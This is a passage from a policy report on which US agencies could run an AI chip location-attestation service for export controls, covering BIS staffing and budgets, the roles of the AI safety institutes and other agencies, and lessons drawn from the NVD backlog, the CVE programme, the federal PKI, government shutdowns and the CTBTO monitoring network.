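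BIS would probably do better to build the registry as a separate unclassified database and link it to CUESS by licence number. Staff could copy the registry into a classified system to compare it with intelligence, so no classified information would have to enter the registry. This is a fairly ordinary software project, and a small team could build a first version within a year.

Representative Jason Crow's bill to modernise BIS's computers, H.R. 4920, would help more with following up failures than with the registry. It would have BIS replace its main systems with a unified environment by the end of fiscal 2030 (CongressDocket, *H.R. 4920*). The bill went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in August 2025 and had made no progress by December (Congress.wiki 2025). In June 2026 Crow offered similar text as an amendment to the defence bill (Crow 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print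 119-33*). His amendment calls for a single system to manage cases and contacts with companies, which would help an analyst who has to check an owner's licence, past failures and correspondence before deciding whether to send an officer.

Crow's text provides no money, though. It applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it lists what BIS "should" include in the new system, not what it must include. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) sought only $3.5 million to begin a broader modernisation, and its contents list shows that item beside a cut to contract support for the bureau's computers. In a letter to appropriators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) called the modernisation of BIS's technical infrastructure long overdue. Even if Congress paid for all of it, fiscal 2030 ends almost three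 years after the likely deadline for the chip security rule.

### Hiring security engineers

The example needed perhaps ten people for the software and keys, so the cost is trivial beside a $450 million budget. Pay is still a problem because most federal civil servants are on the General Schedule, which caps salaries at a little under $200,000 a year. A senior security engineer at a chipmaker or AI company can earn far more, especially with shares. The pending bill gives Commerce no special hiring power to pay above the cap.

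Some good people will take the lower salary for a job that matters to national security, and BIS has recruited engineers before. But they would be joining a unit that doesn't exist yet, in a bureau that has recently lost several engineers. If the work involves classified information, they would also need a security clearance, which can take months. For a team of ten, losing two people would be as serious as Export Administration losing a fifth of its staff.

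Within BIS, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS) does the work most like checking hardware and software for security risks. About half of a group of roughly 85 people there had left or been pushed out by April 2026, including its executive director and deputy, according to Transport Topics. The 2027 request contains no increase for the office because Kessler expects its workload to stay steady.

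### Investigating failures abroad

BIS is best prepared for the last of the four jobs. It made 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, up from 1,033 ten years earlier, on goods ranging from machine tools to firearms. The 600 visits a year in the example would add about 40 percent to the 2023 total. They would also take longer than many existing checks, since the example allows a week for two officers at each data centre.

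BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025), which reported on a bill to require at least 20. A year later Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25, though the two counts may not cover the same jobs. The 600 visits would need 28 officers working full time, so BIS's overseas staff could not complete them even if it did nothing else. With 65 officers, the visits would take a little over 40 percent of their time. Visits therefore depend more directly on the 2027 request than any other part of the scheme does.

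Remote checks would make those officers more useful by showing them which sites to visit. In June, Kamlager-Dove, the sponsor of the 2025 bill, proposed another measure that is partly about choosing better targets for end-use checks (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, 2026).

Most attestation failures would call for a helpful phone call rather than an investigation, but BIS may be shifting away from offering that help. The think tank CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise describes a department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. A data centre manager in Jakarta whose chips fail attestation because of an unlisted driver needs someone to explain the problem. If the only people available are agents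 looking for violations, owners will report late and admit as little as possible.

It is also unclear whether BIS acts on what it finds. In November 2026, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported allegations by former officials that Commerce had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. BIS agents did help obtain the 2026 indictment of three people accused of diverting servers worth billions of dollars, but one case doesn't disprove the allegations. If they are even partly true, faster detection would give BIS more evidence without leading to more enforcement.

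### Growing into the job

The optimistic case starts with rising penalties. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and Kessler told Congress that administrative penalties for 2026 were already double the previous year's amount by July. The 2025 total is more than BIS's 2026 budget. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Fines normally go to the Treasury, so BIS can't spend them, but they make a larger budget easier to defend.

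The penalties are weaker evidence that BIS could handle attestation cases. Three settlements and penalties that Kessler mentioned, against Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, totaled $383 million. These large companies have American assets and keep good records, and each case probably took a few skilled people a long time. Location checks would produce thousands of small cases, many against resellers whose assets BIS could not reach.

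BIS's legal powers are a stronger reason for optimism. The export control law of 2018 strengthened its powers to investigate, including through undercover operations. BIS can also issue rules without first asking for public comments, and the November rule took effect on the day it was published. BIS could use the same powers to require exporters to report each chip's public key and location, starting with the five countries in the November rule. It could do this before Congress finishes work on the defence bill.

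BIS can also absorb new staff when Congress gives it money quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS used emergency funds to create 57 temporary positions, and later made 56 of them permanent. But the expansion now proposed is much larger. Enforcement gained 76 positions between 2013 and 2024, and the 2027 request would add almost five times as many in a single year.

OICTS is the closest precedent for a new technical unit inside BIS. It joined the bureau in fiscal 2022 and received its 104 positions in fiscal 2023. BIS issued the final rule on connected vehicles, its first for a whole industry, in January 2025, more than two years after fiscal 2023 began. The rule's ban on foreign-adversary software starts with model year 2027, and its hardware ban with model year 2030. Hiring doesn't account for all of that time, since carmakers needed years to change their designs. Still, with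 over a hundred funded positions, OICTS took more than twice as long to produce one rule as Commerce would have for the chip security rule. OICTS also didn't have to run a service afterward.

The budget calendar makes a one-year timeline look even less likely. The administration wrote its 2027 request before either chamber put the chip security measure into its defence bill. Unless Congress adds money to the 2027 appropriation or lets Commerce move funds from elsewhere, the first budget that could include an attestation service is the one for fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026, Commerce would have three months from the start of fiscal 2028 to advertise the jobs, clear the recruits, and build, test and open the verifier before the rule's deadline.

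In that year BIS could realistically open a basic registry, assign some of its new agents to chips, hire two or three engineers who know enough to question what a chipmaker tells them, and run a trial with a handful of exporters. It could not by then run its own checking servers and manage its own keys at the standard that five million chips require. A more realistic date for that is 2029 or 2030, and only if Congress pays for engineers as well as agents and the bureau can keep them.

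## Whether AI safety institutes or other agencies could do it

If BIS can't run its own checking servers until 2029 or 2030, another agency might be able to do so sooner. Avellar and Grunewald list three parties that could do the verification: BIS, the exporter, and independent BIS-accredited auditors. They don't list other government agencies, although several have far more cryptographers than BIS.

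The pending bill probably wouldn't prevent Commerce from using an AI safety institute or another agency. The House Rules Committee's June text gives the power to verify chips to the Secretary of Commerce, not to BIS, and the Secretary could presumably assign that work to NIST, which is also part of Commerce. The Secretary would have to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but the text doesn't assign them any operations. The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy work from another, so Commerce could still pay one of them to run a service.

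| Candidate | Legal mandate | Export licence data | Cryptographic and hardware staff | Round-the-clock services | Power to act on a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary testing of AI models | In the same department as BIS | Mainly AI researchers | No | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research for the UK government | No | Mainly AI researchers; some infrastructure research | No | None |
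| NIST's cryptographers | Standards and product validation | In the same department as BIS | Strong on cryptography | NIST runs internet time servers | None |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intelligence and protecting military systems | Through the Defense Department | Strong on both | Yes | None over exports |
| CISA, the cybersecurity agency | Protecting US civilian networks | No | Mainly network security | Yes | None over exports |
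| Energy Department laboratories | Research and nuclear security | Through the Energy Department | Strong on hardware | Supercomputers | None |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Shared services for federal agencies | No | Some certificate specialists | Yes | None over exports |

None of the candidates can fine smugglers, so BIS would have to be part of any arrangement. Their lack of licence data is less of an obstacle. To check a chip, a verifier needs its public key and approved area, but not the buyer's name, the price or the intelligence reports in the licence file. BIS could send the verifier a short daily list of keys and approved areas and keep the rest, as long as Commerce's lawyers were satisfied that this complied with the confidentiality rules in export control law.

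### CAISI's budget and mandate

CAISI, the NIST office that tests AI models, was recently renamed CAISSI, though most documents about its budget use the old name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's duties as making voluntary agreements with AI developers, leading unclassified evaluations of American and foreign models, and helping write security guidelines. The list doesn't mention chips, keys or export enforcement. The office is also supposed to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which would be awkward if it also ran compulsory checks on American chips abroad.

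Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. A loan from a federal technology fund brings the 2026 total to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for at most about 43 people, even if CAISI spent nothing on computing. The ten specialists in software and cryptographic keys in the earlier example would cost $3.5 million, more than a third of CAISI's regular budget.

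The administration has asked for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. That equals the lowest estimate for the attestation scheme, but the increase is meant for testing advanced models, examining Chinese ones and assessing AI progress. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year for the work the administration's AI Action Plan already assigns to it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has told a member of Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

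Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But neither AI companies nor other agencies have to act on its findings. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before Commerce blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and its results apparently had little influence on the decision. If CAISI ran a verifier without more authority, it could report 10,000 missing chips but couldn't make anyone open a case.

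CAISI has also had an unsettled year. The White House removed one director in April after four days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Former officials say the White House has since asked CAISI staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A verifier would need to publish its rules and error rates, or foreign owners would have good reason to suspect that a failed check was political.

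A bill that would put CAISI into law could make it more stable. The House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, less than the administration requested, and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Neither change would prepare CAISI to look after keys.

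### The UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger. It receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, according to its website. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October for testing, research and the development of technical standards.

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's science department. It has no direct regulatory powers and no part in American export licensing, so it would need BIS's data to check a chip in Malaysia, and BIS's help if the chip failed the check. Its research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards and control, all of which concern the behaviour of AI models.

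AISI is, however, getting closer to hardware work. In January 2026 the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* asked for information from hardware vendors, specialists in cryptography and verification, and experts in confidential computing, the field that chip attestation comes from. According to the trade body techUK's *Member roundtable*, the responses will inform a research programme that AISI leads with the science department and the National Cyber Security Centre. The programme aims to protect AI models from theft and sabotage, not to find smuggled chips, but some of the same people could judge whether a chip's attestation is hard to forge.

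### Why testing models is different from running a verifier

A model evaluation is a finite project in which a team designs a test, runs it, reads the output and writes a report. If someone finds a mistake in the scoring, the team can correct it and run the test again.

Mistakes with keys are harder to undo than mistakes in evaluations. If an engineer copies the verifier's signing key to a laptop for an afternoon to fix an urgent fault, nobody can later prove that the key is still secret, so the agency has to replace it and tell everyone who relies on its verdicts. Delays also matter more than they do in evaluations, because revoking a stolen key a week late gives the thief another week to use it.

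Running a verifier also requires different staff from the researchers AISI and CAISI hire, who like open questions. Verifier staff must load the right reference file after every driver release, follow the same script at every key ceremony and keep logs that a court will accept. Researchers could learn this work, but good ones might not stay in the job long.

The institutes could contribute more by designing the trial that should come before any large scheme. To measure the monthly failure rate to within about 20 percent, they would need to observe roughly 100 independent failures, because the random error in a count of 100 is about 10 and a 95 percent interval extends about twice that far on either side. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent a month, that takes 100,000 chips for one month, or 25,000 for four. If chips always fail in whole servers of eight, the trial has to be eight times as large.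 A small trial with a few friendly exporters could therefore give a badly misleading estimate of how many analysts to hire.

They could also attack a test copy of the verifier with forged reports. If 3,000 randomly chosen forgeries all fail, the testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of forgeries of that kind would pass. But smugglers will search for a kind that works, so the testers have to do the same, preferably with the best AI models available. The June text requires Commerce to estimate smugglers' costs, and an estimate that ignored AI would soon be out of date. AISI already studies how much AI helps cyber attackers, which would be useful for that estimate.

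### US agencies with relevant skills

NIST's cryptographers write standards that a verifier would have to follow, and many foreign companies use them voluntarily. In an April letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), members of the House called NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards. NIST could also redirect some of its own money. IFP says that about 70 percent of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible. The scheme in the example, at $27 million to $38 million a year, would take 3.5 to 5 percent of that flexible part from NIST's other laboratories.

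NIST's impartiality is also the best reason not to have it run the attestation service. Companies can discuss flaws in their products with NIST fairly openly because it doesn't punish them. If its verdicts led to fines, their lawyers would want to approve every conversation. CAISI would have the same problem, perhaps worse, because its access to new AI models depends on voluntary agreements with companies that buy enormous numbers of chips.

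On capability alone, the NSA would be the obvious choice. It has managed cryptographic keys for the US military for decades, employs specialists in attacking hardware, and has staff working through the night.

But many foreign customers would find an NSA verifier hard to accept. Attestation reports reveal firmware and driver versions, so reports from five million chips would show each day which data centres are behind on their security updates, and part of the NSA's job is breaking into foreign computers. The agency might never misuse this information, but a foreign bank or ministry couldn't check. Customers also remember the 2013 newspaper reports, based on leaked documents, that the NSA had put a weakness into a random number generator that NIST had standardised. NIST later withdrew the generator. Huawei would use customers' distrust of an NSA verifier to promote its own products.

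Using a different agency would reduce this suspicion but not remove it, since any American agency might pass its data to the NSA. Collecting less data would help more. Under the passport model, the government would receive only signed verdicts, which could leave out the firmware versions. The NSA could still approve the hardware that protects the keys and try to break a test system, without seeing any customer's reports. A verifier run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would raise similar doubts, because the centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

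CISA watches for cyberattacks around the clock and warns companies about flaws in products they use. That experience would help if researchers broke the security of a whole class of chips and thousands of owners needed instructions on the same day. But its main job is to protect networks inside the United States, and every covered chip would be abroad. The government has also been inconsistent about involving CISA in AI. IFP notes that the agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release. An executive order of 2 June then gave work on advanced AI to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). A chip service would have to compete with that work for staff.

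The Energy Department's laboratories are the best place to test hardware. Sandia makes specialised chips for nuclear weapons, and several laboratories have developed seals and sensors for checking arms control agreements, where the inspected party may also be trying to cheat. Most of the department's laboratories are federally funded research centres, and the June text directs Commerce to seek advice from such centres. Energy also reviews export licences, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI there. The laboratories run supercomputers around the clock, but they mostly do research, and their best engineers would probably rather look for flaws in a verifier than help users with old drivers. A nuclear weapons laboratory also might not do much to reassure the bank in Frankfurt.

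The General Services Administration (GSA) is best known for managing government buildings and purchasing, but it also runs Login.gov, through which the public signs in to federal websites. It manages the root certificate authority for the federal government's own certificates as well. It therefore has experience with public services and key ceremonies, and it has little reason to spy on anyone. However, it has no particular expertise in AI chips, and in March 2025 it closed 18F, its in-house team of software specialists. GSA could probably run a verifier that someone else had designed and tested, but it would struggle to work out why a new chip was producing strange measurements.

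### Dividing the work

Given these strengths, NIST could write the technical criteria, GSA could run the verifier and landmark servers, and BIS could keep the chip registry and enforce the rules. A Department of Energy laboratory could test the system before it opens and every year afterwards. BIS would decide what counts as a pass, within NIST's criteria, which would make it the "verifier owner" in RFC 9334's terms.

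Each boundary between agencies would add some delay and create a place where work could get lost.

| What passes between agencies | Likely delay | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, from NIST to GSA | Months, if every change needs public comment | GSA can't accept a new chip model that the criteria don't cover |
| Registry changes, from BIS to GSA | A day | Chips fail because GSA has their old address |
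| Unexplained failures, from GSA to BIS | A day or more | GSA closes a case as a network fault without checking the owner's history |
| Technical questions, from BIS to GSA | Several days | BIS accuses an owner before it gets the answer |
| News of a hardware flaw, from NIST to BIS and GSA | Days, if each agency waits for the one before | Stolen keys keep passing while officials seek approval |

With nearly 240 new cases each working day, an extra two-day delay would add almost 480 open cases at any time. That is tolerable if outdated drivers cause most of them. The delay does more harm in the few real thefts, because investigators lose two days of shipping records, camera footage and witnesses' memories.

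The three agencies could be slow to respond to a hardware flaw. If NIST took a day to assess it, BIS a day to decide what to do and GSA a day to change the software, the verifier would apply the wrong rules for three days. The agencies could avoid this by agreeing in advance that GSA may mark a class of chips "unconfirmed" for 72 hours on advice from one named NIST engineer. BIS would decide what to do within that time. NIST's criteria should also let GSA accept a new driver's signed reference values without waiting for NIST to approve each version.

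Some gaps would be legal or financial. To fine an owner, BIS might need a GSA engineer to explain the logs to a judge, so GSA would have to keep those logs for years and make the engineer available. Congress also funds GSA and Commerce through different appropriations bills, so in a partial shutdown GSA could keep finding missing chips and referring cases while the BIS staff who handle them were furloughed. Commerce could write most of these duties into its agreement with GSA, which could also set response times and name one official responsible for the whole service. Without that official, each agency could meet its own targets while neither acted on a stolen rack of chips for weeks.

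Keeping everything inside Commerce would avoid some of these problems. NIST could both write the criteria and run the service, and the Secretary could settle disputes between NIST and BIS. But NIST would then be judging its own work and would risk its good relations with industry.

Either way, BIS would still need most of the people. The example had 104 staff plus ten specialists for software and keys. GSA could take the ten specialists and the five-person desk. If it also ran a help desk for the easiest 90 percent of failures, at 20 minutes each, it would take over the work of about 11 analysts. BIS would be left with 60 analysts and 28 visiting officers, or 88 of the 114 people. The split would spare BIS from hiring the engineers it is least likely to recruit. It could also save perhaps a year, because NIST and GSA already employ people who do similar work. But a service that opened in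 2028 would still send its unexplained failures to an enforcement unit that already has more cases than it can handle.

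## How reliably governments have run comparable technical services

NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) receives cases faster than its analysts can clear them. It has had a backlog since February 2024, for reasons that had little to do with servers or cryptography. Chip attestation has something in common with the NVD, and also with the CVE catalogue that supplies the NVD's entries, the federal government's own certificates, BIS licensing during shutdowns, and the international network that monitors for nuclear tests.

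### The National Vulnerability Database

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists publicly known security flaws in software and hardware. New entries arrive automatically, usually within an hour of publication. Analysts then add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, a step NIST calls "enrichment". Security teams use these details to decide which flaws to fix first. NIST runs the database, but the analysts work for a contractor.

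In February 2024, the analysts' contract lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the problem began in January 2021, when a larger company bought the contractor. Only small businesses could hold the contract, so the contractor could not compete for the next one. NIST's managers knew about the problem by July 2022, 19 months before the lapse.

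At the same time, the cybersecurity agency CISA did not renew its funding arrangement with the NVD for 2024. It had paid nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, about half of the NVD's funding. The division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more money because the laboratory had other priorities, and NIST's leaders transferred extra money only after enrichment had been stopped for more than a month. They awarded a new contract in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November. A three-month gap between contracts therefore reduced the NVD's capacity for about nine months.

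NIST promised in May 2024 to clear the backlog by the end of September. The backlog stood at about 13,000 flaws at the start of June, and the inspector general calculated that NIST would have to process 6,200 a month to meet that deadline. NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and could have processed only about 5,300 even with every analyst trained and doing nothing else. The figures imply that about 2,950 new flaws were arriving each month, so at 5,300 a month NIST would have cut the backlog by 2,350 a month and finished in mid-November. The backlog grew to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

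An attestation service could get stuck in the same way if it hired only enough people for an average month. In the earlier example, 71 analysts can clear 5,000 failed checks a month, which is also how many arrive. If a contract lapse stopped their work for three months, they would return to a backlog of 15,000 cases and never clear it. Seven more analysts could clear an extra 500 a month, which would eliminate the backlog in two and a half years.

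Poor input data also slowed the NVD's analysts. They spent most of their time listing the affected products in a machine-readable format. Vendors often got the format wrong, so the analysts had to redo their entries, and companies could submit changes to the dictionary of product names only by email. CISA, which had started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, stopped listing affected products that December, partly because it took so long. An attestation service would have similar trouble with registry entries if it let owners enter addresses and serial numbers in any format.

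NIST and CISA also duplicated some of each other's work, at least 21,000 times by the end of 2025, although both used the same contractor. NIST wouldn't publish CISA's data until March 2025 because its own system couldn't show who had supplied it. An attestation database that combines verdicts from Nvidia, a contractor and an agency should record the source of each verdict from the start.

The scoring was also difficult because it required judgement. Three of the inspector general's specialists rated a sample of flaws, two to each flaw, and the two agreed fully on only 8 of 69. NIST replied that its own analysts receive months of training and that someone checks every score. The test is therefore better evidence of how hard the scoring is than of how good NIST's scores are. An agency could test its attestation analysts the same way, by giving two of them the same failed checks and counting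 how often they agree.

NIST accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations but objected to the evaluation. Its lawyers said the evaluation did not account for NIST's legal duties, including a duty to score flaws in open-source software, and gave too little weight to a surge in reports linked to AI. Submissions did surge, and NIST (2026) reports that they rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. It also reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. But neither the surge nor the legal duties explain why NIST had no contract in place after 19 months' warning.

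In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw. It now prioritizes those that meet certain criteria, and it has moved backlogged entries from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled". Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, explained that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The inspector general had projected more than 60,000 new flaws for 2026. By mid-September there were more than 67,000, with 96,000 forecast for the year, according to O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. If NIST enriched as many flaws as in 2025, it would cover about 44 percent of that forecast total.

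Putting the most dangerous flaws first is sensible, but NIST's record on them is mixed. The inspector general thought one weekday was a reasonable time to finish enrichment, and NIST missed that standard for 34 percent of a group of 226 flaws that attackers were already using. An attestation service could also put its riskiest cases first, but smugglers would try to learn which cases it leaves until last.

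### The catalogue of software flaws

The entries in the NVD come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each flaw a standard number so that people can tell when they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has run the programme since 1999, and CISA is the programme's only federal sponsor. More than 530 companies, research groups and government agencies can also assign numbers, so the programme does not rely on MITRE for all of the work.

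The CVE program, a database of software flaws, depends on MITRE's contract. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. MITRE said the website would stay up but no new flaws would be added after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025). The service never stopped. The night before the deadline, CISA used an option to extend the contract by 11 months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

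CISA and MITRE disagreed about why the CVE programme almost stopped. MITRE cited expiring funding, while Hartman, writing for CISA in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, said there was "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". A CISA official later blamed a delay caused by a broad internal review of contracts. If that is right, an administrative delay almost stopped the programme even though it had funding. The same could happen to an attestation service with a secure budget.

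By January 2026 the CVE programme was no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. Minutes of the CVE Board (2026), which mostly advises on the programme, record an assurance that funding would not end abruptly in March and that plans extended well beyond then. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to sources, CISA had moved the programme to a protected line in its budget. Pete Allor, a board member, said the programme had previously competed for leftover money.

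Few outsiders can check how secure the new arrangement is, because CISA and MITRE have not published the contract. MITRE has refused one board member's repeated requests to see it. Congress has not guaranteed the programme either. Two House Democrats proposed writing it into law through the fiscal 2027 defence bill, but the Rules Committee did not select their amendment for a vote, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Lindsey Cerkovnik, who oversees the programme at CISA, welcomed the idea of legal recognition but warned that detailed rules could make the programme hard to adapt. She also pointed out that CISA and its parent department had kept it going without a lapse for more than 26 years.

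That record deserves some weight, since few private services last as long. But a single day's scare led users to look for alternatives. A security company reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered, and some Europeans are reluctant to rely on a programme that depends on one US contract. The EU's cybersecurity agency now oversees some of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, and it wants the same rank in the programme as CISA and MITRE.

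Foreign chip owners would have more reason to worry than CVE users, because a failed check could lead to a fine. They would also have fewer ways to protect themselves, since nobody can get fresh verdicts on a chip in advance the way companies can reserve CVE numbers. If the verifier's contract lapsed for a month, there would be no evidence of where the chips were during that month.

### Government certificates

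The US federal government has its own public key infrastructure, the Federal PKI. Agencies and approved companies issue its certificates under a root certificate authority that the General Services Administration manages. Millions of federal employees and contractors have these certificates on their identity cards, which they use to log in to computers and sign documents. A committee of agencies sets the rules, and outside auditors check that the operators follow them.

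The Federal PKI is the US government service that most closely resembles the key management in an attestation scheme, and it seems to have worked fairly well. In October 2020 GSA's operators created a new root key to replace the old one, and agencies spent the following months installing its certificate on their computers. An agency that missed the change could have locked its own staff out. No outage as large as the NVD's became public, though agencies have little reason to publicize small ones. GSA therefore has experience with both key ceremonies and moving a very large group of users from one root to another.

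However, federal PKI policy only requires certificates and revocation lists to be available at least 99 percent of the time. By the earlier arithmetic, that would be enough for a service that just flags missing chips, but the allowed downtime could stop every chip in a scheme with one-day permits.

Most public federal websites use certificates from commercial companies because browsers don't generally trust the government's own root certificate. A replacement certificate is cheap and takes minutes to install, but staff have to buy and install it. Many of those staff were furloughed during the 35-day government shutdown that began on 22 December 2018. The internet security company Netcraft found that more than 80 certificates on .gov sites had expired by 10 January 2019, and more than 130 about a week later. The expired certificates included some for payment pages and remote access services.

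Visitors to some of the sites could click past their browser's warning, but other sites were unreachable because the agency had told browsers to refuse any insecure connection. The certificate for one of these unreachable sites, at the Justice Department, had expired on 17 December, five days before the shutdown. Someone would probably have noticed and fixed it in normal times, but staff were on furlough, so the outage lasted a long time.

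This risk has grown since the 2019 shutdown because the industry has cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates, which was 825 days at the time. It fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029. If expiry dates are evenly spread and nobody renews anything, the share of certificates that expire during a shutdown is roughly the shutdown's length divided by the certificate lifetime.

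| Maximum certificate life | Share expiring in 35 days | Share expiring in 43 days |
|---|---|---|
| 825 days (2018) | 4% | 5% |
| 200 days (from March 2026) | 18% | 22% |
| 47 days (from March 2029) | 74% | 91% |

Many agencies already use software that renews certificates automatically, and a network of 450 landmark servers would need it too. If each server had a public website certificate valid for 47 days, a 43-day shutdown without automatic renewal would take about 412 of them offline. Each lost landmark would make honest chips harder to locate.

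### BIS during shutdowns

The 2025 shutdown, which ran from 1 October to 12 November, affected BIS's licensing and enforcement very differently.

During a funding lapse, BIS generally stopped processing pending and new license applications, as well as requests to classify products, according to International Trade Insights (2025). It made an exception for emergencies. Exporters who want priority during a lapse have to justify it on the application and by email, for example by showing that the goods support a US military operation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license processing focusing on national security safety*.

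Thompson Hine's *Status of trade related agency operations during government shutdown* (2025) describes BIS's plan to keep monitoring open investigations, start new ones and act against illegal exports during a shutdown. The trade association AAEI, citing Commerce shutdown guidance, notes that almost 70 percent of BIS staff are exempt from furlough, either because their work is essential or because their pay comes from other sources. These plans don't show how many cases BIS closed. Essential staff also have to work without pay until a shutdown ends, which makes it harder to keep specialists who have better offers.

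Whether attestation staff could work through a shutdown would depend largely on whether they belong to the enforcement or licensing side of BIS. If Commerce puts the analysts in the enforcement unit and classes them as essential, they could keep investigating failed checks. Updating the chip registry looks more like licensing work. In the earlier example, a tenth of the five million chips move or change hands each year, or about 59,000 in a 43-day shutdown. If the owners moved them as planned and nobody at BIS updated the records, all of those chips would appear to be in the wrong place. At 500 chips to a lot, one person could have recorded the roughly 118 moves in that time.

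A government shutdown can also interrupt contractors' work. On 1 October 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) notified holders of its shared-services contracts that BIS and seven other offices had shut down all but their excepted operations. Officials had to decide which contracts those operations needed. A company running Commerce's landmark servers would want that decision in writing before funding lapsed.

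Rulemaking also stopped, except for rules connected with military support or the protection of life and property. A similar stoppage could disrupt the Chip Security Act's timetable. If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026, the 95 days between the proposed and final rules would begin a few days before the new fiscal year. Another 43-day shutdown that autumn could take up almost half of that period, when officials should be reading public comments.

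Recovery takes longer than the shutdown. After the 35-day shutdown of 2018–2019, licensing staff faced a heavy backlog and could promise only to take applications in the order they had arrived, according to FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*. The agency was already behind when the 2025 shutdown began. Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stalled, which sources blamed on internal turmoil and the loss of experts. The shutdown's effects are therefore hard to separate from the earlier delays.

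### The nuclear test monitoring network

The International Monitoring System is the best evidence that governments can run a demanding technical network for decades. It looks for nuclear explosions with seismic stations, underwater microphones, infrasound sensors for very low-pitched sound in the air, and filters that collect radioactive particles. The nuclear test ban treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna coordinates the network and analyses the data, while institutions in the host countries usually operate the stations.

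The CTBTO has roughly 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year, or some $400,000 per station, although the money also pays for the data centre and preparing on-site inspections. A landmark server in a locked cage would cost $24,000 a year on the earlier assumptions. It would be in a commercial data centre, while some of the CTBTO's stations are in Antarctica or on remote islands, so the monitoring network's cost is a better guide to the staff a system of landmark servers needs than to the price of its equipment.

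The International Monitoring System, the network the CTBTO uses to detect nuclear tests, took a long time to build. The CTBTO certified the first stations in 2000, and by the mid-2020s it had certified a little over 300 of the 337 facilities. The network still detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests from 2006 to 2017, although it was far from complete at the time of the first.

The CTBTO's operating requirements call for data at least 98 percent of the time from seismic, underwater-sound and infrasound stations, and 95 percent from stations that collect radioactive particles. Individual stations have fallen far short of this. A tsunami destroyed the underwater-sound station on Chile's Robinson Crusoe Island in February 2010, and the station did not return to service until 2014. When one of the 11 planned underwater-sound stations is out for a full year, their combined availability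 for that year can't exceed 91 percent. About a tenth of all the planned facilities are still uncertified, so the full network the treaty describes has never reached 98 percent either.

The network still detects explosions because many stations can pick up the same one. If several landmark servers could reach each chip, the agency could likewise tolerate repairs that take weeks at one site. The central verifier would need its own backup because landmarks cannot issue verdicts.

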